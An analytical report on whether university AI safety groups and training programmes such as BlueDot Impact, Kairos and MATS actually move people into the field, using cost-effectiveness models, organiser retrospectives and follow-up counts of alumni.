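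Students who organise a course give up less than the professionals Bergal is addressing, because a second-year undergraduate can rarely do a year's worth of useful research in a year. If the course displaces the equivalent of only three months of direct work, it comes out ahead in all four rows. The organiser may still learn less and start their own career later.

80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation for BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and just under 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Averaged over everyone BlueDot reached, that is a Δp of about 1.4%.

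The conclusion depends on the 10% figure, which is an assumption. At 1%, BlueDot would be responsible for about ten careers, a much less obvious success for seven people over several years. The same article puts the number of people working full-time on risks from advanced AI in 2025 at "over a thousand", so either the 1,000 BlueDot alumni make up a very large part of the field or the two counts define an AI safety job differently.

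### When recruiting does harm

Both Δp and v can be negative. A bad course can put people off, and 80,000 Hours notes that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. 80,000 Hours thinks this is rare, but admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey. Bergal warns that field-builders can also misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience or give influence to people who make the field worse, though she believes the benefits have been substantially larger than the harms.

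The more serious worry is that some recruits will make AI systems more capable. In the discussion under Bergal's post, one commenter argued that recruiting by people worried about AI had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter said that anyone who counts those companies among the effects of the recruiting should probably conclude that it has done much more harm than good. Bergal answered that they should also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk, because without it the world would face the same dangers with less preparation. She also thinks that AI now attracts so much money and talent from elsewhere that new recruits can speed it up far less than the early ones did.

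The second half of that answer is more useful for judging a student group today because it doesn't depend on knowing what would have happened without the companies. Another commenter offered a calculation with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on improving AI capabilities and 1,000 work on safety, a programme that sends 500 people to each side changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. That is an improvement if the ratio is what matters, but the extra 500 people working on capabilities could still make things worse if the main danger is that capabilities advance too quickly.

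### The 2023 cost-effectiveness models

In July 2023, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gave a much more detailed version of this calculation, using models that researchers had built for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of research done now by a machine learning scientist of average ability, working at peak productivity on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them).

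For each participant, the modellers calculated:

**QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt**

The integral runs over 60 years. Scientist-equivalence weights people by the kind of job they end up in, with 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. The modellers did the calculation with and without the programme, then divided the difference by the cost.

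Their simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The students graduate in two years and work until year 60. The programme leads those who become scientists to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the ten together add 11.6, or 58 QARYs per million dollars. All of this value comes from changing what future scientists study, because the programme doesn't make anyone more likely to become a scientist.

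The student group in the model has a budget of $350,000 and is a composite of expensive, high-engagement groups at top universities such as Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The table shows how its estimated cost-effectiveness changed as the modellers added each set of factors. It also covers an undergraduate research stipend scheme and the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students.

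| Factors included so far | Student group | Undergraduate stipends | Atlas Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 520 | 560 | 15 |
| Chances of each kind of career | 470 | 2,600 | 39 |
| Ability and relevance of research topic | 2,800 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 140 | 340 | 4.7 |

All figures are in QARYs per million dollars. The estimate was 170 for paying a talented research scientist directly for a year and 35 for paying a PhD student for five years. The student group therefore looked nearly as cost-effective as hiring the scientist.

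Relevance and delay affected the results most. The modellers relied on the Center's own judgement of how relevant each research topic was, expressed as weights that could range from 0 to 100 or more. They acknowledged that two plausible sets of weights could give results that differed by a factor of a thousand.

They discounted research by 20% for each year of delay, so a year of research done eight years from now counts for about a sixth of a year done today. They argued that early work has much more influence because young research fields grow exponentially, and they thought even a 30% rate was plausible. The student group tied for last among the model's four student programmes at a very low discount rate but ranked first at a very high one, because some of its members were already PhD students who would start research soon.

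The close result between the student group and the scientist is less informative than it looks. The modellers assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Those assumptions give 100 QARYs for $500,000, or 84 after small adjustments. A scientist of average ability would have scored about 17 QARYs per million dollars instead of 170, far below the student group. One reader who checked the published code reported that they couldn't find the source of the factor of ten for ability.

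The modellers described most of their inputs as guesses, "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought", and asked people who disagreed to publish their own models. They counted only technical research, so a student who went into policy or ran an organisation was counted as adding nothing. The models are still useful for showing how much depends on a few inputs that nobody has measured, but the figure of 140 is not a sound basis for funding decisions in 2026.

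### The objection from short timelines

A 20% annual discount makes later work less valuable, but someone who expects very capable AI within a few years may think many of today's beginners will never do useful research.

A commenter on Bergal's post made this case. They expected AI systems to outperform top human experts around 2028, and guessed that perhaps half of the people who started seriously studying or working on AI safety over the following year would "forever lag behind frontier AI systems in AI research ability". They would therefore already give lower priority to the earliest stages of recruiting.

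The objection from short timelines is that AI systems may get better at research faster than beginners do. If so, a beginner who starts out behind the systems will never catch up. An experienced researcher who is ahead of them today has at least some useful time left, and a student about to finish a research programme may have a little, but someone in the first week of an introductory fellowship has the furthest to go. Money and organisers' time would then do more good if spent on people who are nearly ready.

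Someone can accept this objection without being certain about 2028 or believing that safety work is hopeless. It also weakens the most vulnerable assumption in the multiplier argument, that the friend in Bergal's example would contribute for the rest of their life. If human research is useful for only three more years, v shrinks for everyone who enters the field and falls to almost nothing for those who need three years to prepare.

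Another commenter replied that people in AI safety do most of their good outside research, by helping others understand AI and what is at stake, and by building tools that might help governments and companies coordinate. The first commenter agreed that the objection applies much less to policy and communications, but added that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, who would gain nothing from working with them. They expected that even a job managing a team of AI agents would soon go to another AI agent unless the person knew a reasonable amount about AI safety.

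The concession is important, but it supports courses for future civil servants, journalists and founders of organisations, which is not the kind of recruiting that many groups do. Most of the training that follows an introductory course still leads to research. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with around 300 in other kinds of fellowship. The objection still applies to a computer science student who takes a course to become a research fellow.

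The other reply is that students can become useful quickly. Bergal wrote in the discussion that people often start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved, and that this is true even of some university students. She thought short timelines counted mainly against programmes for much younger people, such as high-school students. The commenter who had stressed work outside research also doubted that researchers need five years of experience, because AI models can help fill gaps in their knowledge. By both accounts, some people can get ready in time, but whether the inequality holds depends on how many of the people a course brings into the field can do so.

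### Kairos's estimates of time-to-impact

Kairos estimates time-to-impact, the time between a person's first involvement in a programme and useful full-time work in the field. When Kairos began in 2024, its estimate for the top people it supported was one to three years, and it considered redirecting much of its work because that might be too slow. In 2026 it revised the estimate to between five and nine months, and it has since become more eager to support university groups.

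A change of that size could reverse the answer for a group. Take the 60 students from the earlier example, with a Δp of 2% and entrants half as useful as the organiser, and suppose that human work on AI safety will matter for only three more years. If entrants need two years to get ready, each has one useful year left, and together they contribute as much as 0.6 years of the organiser's work. If they need seven months, the total is about 1.45 years, more than the one year the organiser gave up.

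However, the revised estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, which it puts at roughly the top 30% in Pathfinder and perhaps the top 10% in SPAR. Even the other Pathfinder participants are student organisers, who have usually learned the basics before they apply. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how long a typical intro fellowship participant needs, counting from the first meeting.

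It also rests on what Kairos has noticed among its own participants. Kairos says it is hard to be precise about which people it means, and it gives no count of them and no distribution of times. This impression could be too optimistic for two reasons. Staff may see people as promising partly because they move quickly. Also, Pathfinder and SPAR have grown so fast that many of their participants joined recently, and the only recent participants who can already have jobs are those who found them quickly. Neither effect would fully account for a large change that staff saw across many people, but without figures, readers cannot tell how much of the change is real.

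Kairos thinks the main cause is a stronger sense of urgency. More people are taking large risks to get into AI safety, including dropping out of university to start work and leaving well-paid jobs in other industries to retrain. So part of the gain in speed comes from students giving up their degrees, and the inequality leaves out the harm to them if the work does not last.

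## What organisers report from individual universities

Student organisers see their participants every week, and some publish a report at the end of the year. These reports are the best source on what a group did, how many people came and how many stopped coming. They are much weaker evidence of Δp, the added probability that someone enters the field because of a course, since organisers are judging their own work and have no comparison group. Organisers with good news also have more reason to write, and those whose groups shrank and stopped meeting will probably not publish a report.

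### Harvard and MIT, 2022

Over three months in autumn 2022, the reading group of about 15 students became two large organisations. They ran an intro fellowship, two governance courses, two retreats and a scheme that paired 20 students with research mentors, and the Harvard group opened an office. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, more than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week, and several worked nearly full-time. Few student groups have that much organiser time, and the organisers advised smaller groups to get one or two programmes right before adding others.

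The organisers advertised on the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected members to recommend the fellowship to their friends by direct message. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem. Nearly all the facilitators had AI safety research experience, and participants did the reading during two-hour meetings with food. When a cohort early in the week got little out of a reading, the organisers tried to replace that reading before the other cohorts met.

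Even so, only about 60 of the roughly 130 participants were still attending when the organisers wrote their report. Dropout was worse at MIT, and the organisers suspected that the causes were the lack of an office, a late start, fewer friends taking the course together and a local dislike of reading groups. MIT differed from Harvard in all of these ways, so one term was not enough to tell which of them mattered.

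Many participants said their favourite material was recent work on interpretability, but it came in weeks 7 and 8, after much of the group had dropped out. The organisers decided to bring technical material forward. That may have been the right decision, but the people still there in week 8 were probably the ones who liked technical material most.

The organisers also regretted how they had treated existing members. They had planned to spend the term on machine learning skills and research, but good applicants kept arriving, so they spent most of it on the introductory course. At MIT, experienced members had no advanced meetings until late in the term. The mentoring scheme started in late October, so most of its students did little research. One organiser, answering questions under the report, guessed that the scheme had six to ten projects and that almost none of the students had done research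 before. This organiser thought the main benefit was what the students learned, and advised groups without experienced mentors to teach machine learning instead, because a badly supervised project can put someone off AI safety altogether.

The retreats had 85 attendees in total, and several people at each said they were now significantly more likely to work in AI safety or a related field. Their answers six months later would be more useful.

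### Georgia Tech, 2024 to 2026

Georgia Tech's organisers have published two annual reports. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, which covers 2024–25, they estimate that over 90% of their organisers and engaged members had taken the intro fellowship, but that under 20% of the people who took it became engaged members. The fellowship ran 16 cohorts of six to eight people, so at most about 25 participants became engaged members that year. The 90% figure partly reflects the fellowship's role as the main way into the group, and some of those members might have joined by another route if there had been no course.

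The group also ran an AI safety track at the university's main AI hackathon, a weekend competition with about 350 entrants. Yixiong writes in *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* that teams designed tests of language models' abilities and safety. The winners got $400 and the runners-up $200, and both teams got guaranteed places on the next intro fellowship. Sixteen teams, or about 50 people, submitted projects, but only six projects were solid and relevant, because the rules let teams enter the same project in as many tracks as they liked.

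According to the annual report, about half of the people who submitted went on to take the fellowship or become engaged members. The actual number is unclear. Half of 50 would be 25, but Yixiong estimated that only about 20 entrants had engaged with AI safety more than lightly. If the organisers meant only the six serious teams, which would have had about 19 members, half would be nine or ten. Some of them had won their places as prizes, and others might have applied to the fellowship anyway. The hackathon still seems a good way to find students who would never come to an AI safety event, which is why Yixiong preferred a track at a general competition to a separate one. But it led to enrolment in an introductory course, and most people who take that course go no further.

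Research was harder to organise. No professor at Georgia Tech was actively interested in AI safety, and outside programmes such as SPAR filled up quickly. The organisers tried three things:

- They mentored projects themselves. By 2026 they expected only two of six to produce something publishable, both far behind schedule, because neither the students nor the organisers had enough time.
- They had people choose SPAR mentors whose work interested them and try a research sprint of one or two weeks, after which the organisers would help them approach a mentor. Nobody pursued a project independently afterwards.
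- They ran study groups based on ARENA, a course in the engineering skills that alignment research needs. Of about 40 participants, two still work with the group, and the organisers have now dropped the study groups.

The last result counts against the advice from Harvard and MIT to teach machine learning when mentors are scarce, at least when participants mostly work alone.

In July 2026, Khire, yix and colleagues published the second report, *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. More than 15 members had found paid fellowships or full-time jobs since the previous report, at places including MATS, Anthropic's fellowship programme and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The organisers call the year an outlier. They also accepted about 170 people into their technical and policy fellowships. These figures don't give a placement rate, because one of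 the members who found positions was already an organiser the year before, and others may also have joined earlier. The number of research fellowships in the field has also grown, so the same members would have had better chances in 2026 than in 2024.

The organisers concluded that they should spend more time on fewer people. They observed that almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, showed interest early on. If so, the group probably does more to speed up people already inclined towards AI safety than to persuade others. The students who showed interest early may also have done well because they got most of the organisers' attention.

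The first report estimates that a good first-year student needs two years or more to become useful to industry. A University of Chicago organiser replied that a complete beginner would probably need at least three to get into an organisation that does good research. Kairos's estimate of five to nine months covers its most promising participants, so the figures could all be right, but the longer ones are probably closer for an ordinary first-year on an intro fellowship. The Chicago organiser thought a first research project could save such a student about a year. Three Chicago students who were worried about short timelines had dropped out of university instead.

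### British Columbia, 2024–25

Before their first term, Lucy and Josh wrote that they hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety and, within two years, to have at least four people working on it because of the group. About 50 people took part in their programmes, more than 150 joined the Slack, and over 50 came to the launch event. By the time they wrote their report, they knew of about seven former participants working in AI safety.

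Josh was nonetheless disappointed. He had expected many students to change their career plans once they heard strong arguments about AI risk, because they had thought little about those plans. He tested this by asking participants in the technical course to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The mean was 3.41 in the first session (22 answers) and 3.69 in the last (16 answers). The median was 3.5 both times.

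Even that small rise may reflect who was absent rather than any change in views. The mean would have risen by the same amount if the six people missing from the last session had averaged about 2.7 in the first and nobody else had changed their mind. Josh forgot to repeat the survey the next term, so there are no later results to compare.

The seven people in the field are a more encouraging result than the survey. Josh guesses that the group played a causal role in at least some of their decisions. If it made the difference for only one of the 50 participants, Δp was 2%, which in the earlier worked example was enough for a course to produce three times as much value as its organiser put in. The group could therefore be worthwhile while redirecting far fewer students than Josh had hoped arguments alone would.

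He gives several reasons why more people did not act. Paid jobs are scarce and competitive, and Vancouver has no major AI safety organisation. The university has few interested professors, and the group had no successful alumni to point to. Some students have families to support or satisfy, and others may need months or years to take the arguments seriously. The founders also welcomed people with any concern about AI, including bias and deepfakes, and found that members who worried about extinction were consistently outnumbered.

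Two attempts to get participants to do projects failed. Nobody did one over reading break, and only two people came to a small hackathon in the week before finals. A course based on ARENA did better than Georgia Tech's version. Its 15 participants met for four hours every Thursday evening, with dinner and a PhD student to help them. Few dropped out over the seven weeks, but the group got only halfway through the first chapter.

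### George Washington, 2026

*Reflections on building an AI policy student group* (Robins, 2026) describes starting the AI Policy Accelerator in January 2026 at George Washington University, three blocks from the White House. The group had existed for only one semester when its founder graduated. It had funding and a mentor from Pathfinder, but it was a subgroup of the campus chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign policy organisation, so it had a mailing list and official status without having to register its own club or join an effective altruism group.

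About 50 students came to at least one event, and around a dozen came regularly. The group held talks and workshops, toured the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and took five students to a conference for aspiring AI policy professionals. Its main programme was a writing fellowship in which each participant was meant to write a policy memo. Twelve people signed up and five finished. Robins met his target of five published papers but was underwhelmed because participants skipped workshops, came unprepared and rushed their memos. He would now run a reading group instead.

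Robins estimates that at least three members are on track for AI safety or AI policy careers that they would not otherwise have pursued. He spent about 15 hours a week on the group, and about five other organisers spent about five hours each. Together that is roughly one full-time job for a semester, and three redirected careers would be an excellent result for that much work. But Robins based the figure on his own impressions, a few weeks or months after meeting most of these students, and he acknowledges that some talented members would have done well without him. Participants gave the group 8.7 out of 10 in the exit survey, but he also points out that the survey missed people who had tried the group, disliked it and left.

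Robins had deliberately made the group welcoming to people with no interest in existential risk, and most of the memos were about topics such as deepfakes and mental health chatbots. He doubts that most members could explain RLHF by the end. If he did it again, he would put superintelligence at the centre, much as the founders in British Columbia narrowed their courses to extreme risks.

Few groups publish how many people stay to the end, but three of these four give figures for particular courses.

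| Course | Started | Stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, alignment, 2022 | about 130 | about 60 |
| Harvard and MIT, governance, 2022 | 15 | 14 |
| Georgia Tech, technical, 2025–26 | about 126 | about 50% |
| Georgia Tech, policy, 2025–26 | about 43 | about 85% |
| George Washington, policy writing, 2026 | 12 | 5 |

Technical courses at well-run groups lose about half their participants. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative therefore now suggests starting technical cohorts with ten to twelve people, hoping that five or six will finish. The two policy courses without a large writing assignment kept nearly everyone, which suggests that workload affects retention, though the numbers are small.

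### What thirteen groups agreed on

The 2024 guide from thirteen groups is the broadest collection of organisers' opinions. It is based on an online meeting in June, written retrospectives from seven universities, and a workshop in August where about 15 organisers voted on 21 claims. Some abstained and some split their vote.

| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should mention catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 |
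| Intro fellowships should be selective, for example by accepting under half of applicants | 9 | 2 |
| Participants should do the readings in the session | 9 | 2 |
| Research projects are generally a good activity after the introduction | 7 | 5 |
| A shorter introduction should come before the fellowship | 5 | 2 |
| Coding bootcamps demand too much of students to be worth running | 3.5 | 5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, including sounding doomy | 3.5 | 8 |
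| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Even introductory fellowships should have hands-on content, such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |

Organisers agreed most about how to reach people. They favoured mass emails and department mailing lists, and the separate reports support this. Georgia Tech got the best return from lists sorted by degree and subject, and in British Columbia department newsletters worked better than any other method. Organisers also wanted groups to be open about catastrophic risk, but most rejected the claim about truthful and doomy outreach. That claim combined being truthful with being doomy, and the eight who disagreed were presumably objecting to the tone.

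Organisers advised being selective only when a group has enough applicants to choose from, and recommended a minimum standard over a fixed acceptance rate. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech's group accepted about 39% of technical applicants and 23% of policy applicants, and its organisers believe they missed several great people because they had too few places. They now recommend running more cohorts whenever there are promising applicants to fill them.

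Organisers thought graduate students were important, but shared a frustration at how hard they were to attract. Their best suggestion was to offer graduate students a role as a mentor or leader, as the Harvard and MIT groups did by having PhD students facilitate. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, written after a similar workshop in early 2025, recommends putting graduate students first because they could do useful research within two or three years. A commenter replied that people with little experience have often done some of the best work in AI safety, and that over two years an undergraduate will often be the better choice.

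Organisers disagreed about research projects, bootcamps and how much distance to keep from effective altruism groups. Some of this disagreement may come from differences between campuses. Exclusivity attracts students at some universities and repels them at others, and a research programme that works with ten PhD students on hand may fail without them. In 2022, a University of Southern California organiser had the impression that students liked coding assignments more than discussions about AGI, the opposite of what most of the voters would have predicted.

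Agreement among organisers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had all reached their views separately. The compilers had considered a jointly written guide, but had each university write its own retrospective so that people would not simply adopt one another's opinions. However, organisers had already discussed strategy together at the June meeting, and groups had been copying each other for years by then. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* describes how an organiser who led the Oxford group for a year kept the previous year's plan largely unexamined, believing that cleverer people had already worked it out. The organiser now thinks this was wrong, because nobody had tried many different approaches.

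### Friends, encouragement and the missing next step

Nearly every report describes people joining, or staying, because of someone they knew. At Harvard, friends signed up together. At Georgia Tech, Yixiong had dinner with a student called Parv and made him an organiser within about a week. Parv later did a research fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. Another organiser joined through a friendship and a conversation over pizza. Robins thinks students are motivated partly by ideas and careers but mostly by friends, fun and food.

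Friendship can also change how people see themselves. A student who attended a 2026 workshop held by the Harvard and MIT groups writes in *Are we cooked?* that such events take people who have shown an interest and "calibrate their focus by surrounding them with other like-minded people". This probably helps people give up a conventional career, which is hard to do alone. But some participants may also adopt the group's view of AI because they like the people who hold it, and a survey of career intentions cannot separate these two effects.

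Of the things organisers recommend, direct encouragement takes the least effort. Georgia Tech's leaders have about four one-to-one conversations a week with new people. They ask about plans, suggest programmes to apply to and tell promising students that they would make good organisers. They call these conversations "probably your most underused tool". Their evidence is three success stories chosen afterwards, and they encouraged people who already looked promising. Still, a capable student may plausibly not apply to MATS until someone respected says they should, and a few hours of conversation take far less effort than running another cohort. A group with more promising students than it has time for could learn a lot about the effect of encouragement by choosing at random whom to talk to first.

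Many groups have little to offer students after the introductory course. The Harvard and MIT groups neglected experienced members, the British Columbia group could not get anyone to do a project, and Georgia Tech's organisers say fellowship graduates have no "obvious next thing". Most graduates are not yet good enough for programmes like MATS, and campuses have few mentors. Georgia Tech's organisers wonder whether the gap is worth fixing, since anyone who wants to contribute will eventually have to act without being told what to do. But the gap also filters out students with less free time or money, who may be just as able. The new organisers in British Columbia plan to include a small project, scoped in advance, in each course, which would at least give participants something to show when they apply elsewhere.

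### When the organisers leave

In British Columbia, both founders graduated after the group's first year, and only one participant from the first term's course wanted to facilitate in the second. *Mistakes I made* is a first-person account by an Oxford organiser who took over the group while already busy and stressed, because it felt as if nobody else would. The group had recruited students keen on research, who considered it cooler and higher in status than organising. When it needed a new leader, it had many clever members and few organised ones. The next handover went well, which the organiser puts down to luck.

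These groups advise organisers to identify successors early, give them responsibility gradually, and write down how to do each job and where the passwords are. Georgia Tech also gives prospective organisers a two-week trial, which shows how quickly and reliably they work. *The short timelines strategy* argues for keeping a group running even if very capable AI may arrive soon, because new students come every year, the forecasts could be wrong, and finding a successor is much easier than restarting a group that has shut down.

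At George Washington, three of the main organisers left in the summer of 2026. Robins had already chosen one of the remaining organisers to lead the group next and planned to work with her before the autumn. He writes that if the group ends soon after he graduates, it probably won't have been worth his time. That seems too harsh if he is right about the three members whose careers the group changed, since they would still have those careers.

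Published accounts of AI safety groups that closed are hard to find, and there seems to be no public figure for how many groups outlast their founders. The Oxford and George Washington reports come closest to describing failure, but the Oxford group survived and the George Washington group had a successor in place. A new organiser who relies only on published reports therefore risks crediting success to habits, such as holding one-to-one conversations and serving dinner, that failed groups may also have had.

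### Whether organisers gain the most

Some people think student groups mainly benefit the students who run them, a claim that comes largely from effective altruism groups. In *why do i find myself less involved in EA?*, a former organiser at Brandeis University recalls being annoyed that the effective altruism group there seemed to do so little in the world. The organiser then realised that organising was the action, because some people at the Centre for Effective Altruism and elsewhere believed that most of a group's impact came from recruiting and training organisers.

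The person who had run the Centre's university programme at the time replied that its programmes had concentrated on organisers because the evidence they had seen suggested that much of the impact came from organisers. The reply does not include that evidence. The Centre had explained the strategy at organiser retreats but not consistently elsewhere, and the former head apologised for that. The Centre has since moved towards helping whole groups do well, though the former head still thinks a small, committed core, including organisers, often accounts for much of the value.

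*The short timelines strategy* makes the same claim about AI safety groups, that the most impactful careers to come out of them have often been the organisers' own, but gives no figures. Individual reports are consistent with this. Lucy and Josh conclude that organising "doesn't reliably change students' career plans", but that it was their own way into the field, and both were moving on to direct work. In *I made an AI safety fellowship*, the organiser of a course in Christchurch, New Zealand, with about nine participants a week, writes that the roughly 150 hours it took were the highest-impact thing they had done all year, partly because they learned so much from teaching.

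If the claim is true, a survey of participants will miss much of what a group achieves. A group like British Columbia's, with 50 participants and a leadership team of 12, could change few participants' plans and still be worth running because of its effect on the 12. Participants and organisers also overlap, since most of Georgia Tech's organisers began as participants in its fellowship. An evaluator would have to follow the same people from their first meeting onwards and record when they became organisers.

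However, it is even harder to credit a group for its organisers' careers than for its participants' careers. Josh already thought AI had a double-digit chance of causing extinction within a decade when he co-founded his group. Robins had taken a BlueDot course and spent a summer at an AI safety non-profit. Such students would often have looked for work in the field anyway, so the fair comparison is with an equally committed student who spent the same 15 hours a week on research or an internship. Organising gives students contacts and a reason to write to professionals, and those who lead discussions have to learn the material. Organisers also spend a lot of time booking rooms and ordering food, which prepares them better for running an organisation than for research.

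A funder who accepted the claim would judge a group by what its organisers learn and where they go next, and might prefer several small groups to one large one because each needs its own leaders. The Brandeis organiser's complaint would then apply to AI safety groups too. Students who spend an evening a week on a course usually assume it exists for their benefit, and they should know if its funders are mainly interested in the facilitator.

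## Following participants after the course

Student groups often lose track of people who graduate. A central organisation can follow its participants more easily because they all filled in an application form. BlueDot Impact and Kairos have both used their records to count former participants who now work in AI safety. Their counts show that many people enter the field after these programmes, but neither organisation has published the comparison needed to tell how many entered because of the programmes.

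### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

In 2022, 450 people applied for the alignment course, and BlueDot Impact offered places to 342. Applicants submitted a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience in AI safety and their career plans. From these applications, BlueDot's staff judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety.

About two years later, the staff looked up all 342 people online, checking LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. In January 2024 they also surveyed alumni about what they had done since the course. They concluded that 123 people were working on AI safety roughly full-time, 105 more than at the start. BlueDot reports this as 37% of the group, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.

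| Situation at application and about two years later | People | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety when they applied | 18 | 5% |
| Wanted to enter the field when they applied, and now in it | 85 | 25% |
| Had other career plans or none when they applied, and now in the field | 20 | 6% |
| Not working on AI safety full-time at the follow-up | 219 | 64% |

BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be working in AI safety if they had not taken the course, though the conclusion of the same post makes this claim about all 20. BlueDot says the course accelerated the other 85 by helping them find useful roles sooner and do better in them.

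Looking up everyone was a good decision, because successful alumni are more likely to answer a survey. When the research training programme MATS surveyed its alumni, between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation (MATS, 2026). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) cites a MATS figure of 80% for all alumni from before 2025. The two figures may be based on different definitions of an AI safety job, but MATS itself treats the survey results as an upper bound.

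BlueDot's search has its own sources of error. A software engineer at an AI company may or may not work on safety, and BlueDot does not publish the rule it used to decide which ones do. Staff could also have missed people who put little about their work online, such as civil servants. Finally, BlueDot subtracts 18 from 123, which assumes that all 18 people in the field at the start were still there two years later. If any had left, more than 105 had entered.

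### The cost for each person who entered

BlueDot puts the cost at roughly £440 a student, which comes to about £150,000 for 342 students. The cost of each additional worker depends on how many the course produced.

| People credited to the course | Cost for each |
|---|---|
| All 105 who entered | about £1,400 |
| The 20 with other plans or none | about £7,500 |
| 11 of the 20, the smallest number that is still "most" | about £13,700 |
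| 3 of the 20 | about £50,000 |

The first row is too generous, because by BlueDot's own account 85 of the 105 already wanted to enter the field. The second row is closer to what BlueDot claims. It implies that the course raised the probability of entering the field (the Δp of the multiplier argument) by nearly 6%. In the earlier worked example, a course broke even at 0.67%, and BlueDot would still have exceeded that if it was right about only three of the 20. So the course could have been worthwhile even if BlueDot greatly overestimated its effect, as long as the example's guesses about the value of each career are roughly right.

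BlueDot does not say what the £440 covers, but it could include both facilitators and staff. Facilitators received $1,000 each in early 2022, so one for every six students would have cost about $57,000, or a little over £40,000. Selection and logistics took about four months of one person's time, so £150,000 would have paid for the facilitators and that person's time with money left over.

The cost figure almost certainly leaves out the participants' own time. The seven-week course took about 25 hours of reading and discussion, which for 342 people adds up to about five years of full-time work if everyone finished. The figure also leaves out later training. Someone who took the course in 2022 may have gone on to MATS, which pays its fellows a stipend and must cost far more per person. Both programmes could then count the same job as a success, and a funder who divided each programme's budget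 by its number of successes would underestimate the job's total cost, because each calculation would omit the other programme's spending.

The 85 people whom BlueDot says it accelerated also add to the course's benefit, but BlueDot does not estimate how much sooner they started. If the course brought each of them forward by six months, it added about 42 years of work at roughly £3,500 a year. If it brought them forward by one month, it added seven years at about £21,000 a year. MATS has asked its alumni a similar question. 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These are the alumni's own guesses, but they give a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

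### Who would have entered anyway

People who apply for an alignment course are already interested in alignment. BlueDot then chose about three quarters of them, presumably the more promising ones. Participants would therefore have entered the field at a higher rate than other people with similar degrees even without the course.

The field also changed between the application and the follow-up. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next year newspapers and heads of government took up AI risk. New organisations started hiring. A student with no plans to work on AI safety in January 2022 could have had good reasons to plan on it by January 2024 without taking any course. BlueDot's before-and-after comparison counts this student's change of plan as an effect of the course, unless the survey answers show otherwise.

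This makes the estimate of 20 less reliable. The 20 include people who had done no career planning, but their lack of a plan in 2022 is weak evidence that they would have ended up outside AI safety, especially since they chose to apply for a course on the subject lasting several weeks. On the other hand, applicants have a reason to exaggerate their interest in the field, so the course may have persuaded some of the 85 who wrote that they already wanted to work in it.

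BlueDot barely recorded attendance in 2022, so some of the 123 may hardly have attended, and nobody can check whether people who came every week entered the field more often than people who dropped out after the first meeting. If they did not, the course is an unlikely cause. Even a higher rate among regular attendees would not settle the matter, since the people who keep coming are also the most committed.

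Finally, the people who ran the course also judged whether it had changed someone's career. They compared application forms with later jobs and read the survey answers, but they did not publish the survey questions or say how many people replied, so an outsider cannot repeat the judgement. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the 2022 course with the post's author, was more pessimistic about courses in general in 2024, arguing that people take a course because they are already interested, "so you'll never know the counterfactual". Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, quotes him in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and disagrees that the counterfactual can never be known.

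### BlueDot's claim of 25%

BlueDot Impact says on its current website that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It does not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted, and Thomas-Walters could not find this information or the method behind the figure.

The claim cannot mean that a quarter of everyone BlueDot has taught soon found full-time work in AI safety. The same page lists more than 10,000 alumni, and a quarter of 10,000 is 2,500. In October 2026, introducing an interview with its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, BlueDot Impact estimated that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot's alumni would then make up nearly the whole field, even though some people in it joined before BlueDot existed.

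The numbers could be consistent for several reasons. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, so some of the roles may be outside AI. An impactful role might be part-time or a short fellowship. The 25% might apply only to recent courses, or to people who answered a survey. "Graduates" might mean only those who finished, since BlueDot has attendance requirements and issues completion certificates. An applicant's prospects differ under each reading, and a prospective student who sees the figure beside the words "Build a career in AI safety, fast" will probably assume the most impressive one.

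Other BlueDot figures measure different outcomes in different groups. In a 2025 job advert, BlueDot Impact said that around 1,000 of the more than 5,000 people it had trained were in "high-impact jobs". 80,000 Hours later said that just under 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot had reached were working full-time in AI safety.

| Outcome | Group | Share | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
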